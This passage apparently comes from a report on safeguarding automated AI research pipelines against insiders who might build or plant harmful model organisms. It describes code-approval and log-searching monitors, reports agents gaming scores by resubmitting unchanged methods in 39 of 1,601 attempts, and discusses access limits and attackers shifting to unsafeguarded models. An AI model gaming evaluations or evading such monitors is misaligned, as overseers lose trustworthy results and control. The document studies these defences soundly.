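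Logging is more promising inside a company that runs its own pipeline. Chen and colleagues had one model read the code for every proposed method before the agent could run it, and approval applied only to that exact code. Another monitor then searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, which was far more than people could have read. It found cheating in 39 attempts (2.4 per cent), mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to get a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A person with a motive might try harder, and could also claim to be doing legitimate research.

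A company might instead let only approved people use a pipeline. Staff who build model organisms would be the first to qualify, but some of them also have access to the company's training data, so vetting alone would give the tool to the people who could do the most harm with it. It would be safer if nobody had access to both. The pipeline could accept only behaviours from a list of harmless ones, and keep the organisms and their training data on its own servers, where other researchers could question the organisms without copying them. A second team could review the logs. But these restrictions would make outside checks like the one by Kane and colleagues harder.

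Restricting one tool may also shift work to another. In August 2026, after signs that its Astra model might have dangerous cyber abilities, OpenAI limited where staff could run it. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59 per cent. Staff offset about 85 per cent of that reduction by using more computing power on other models. These employees were doing authorised work, but an attacker who could not use the best agent would have at least as much reason to switch to the next best, which might be an open-weight model with no safeguards.

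A company can protect its training data regardless of which agent an attacker uses. In the worked example, if the company reduced the insider's chance of access from 0.5 to 0.1, the insider with the pipeline would have a 0.08 chance of completing the first two steps, slightly less than the same insider had before the pipeline existed.
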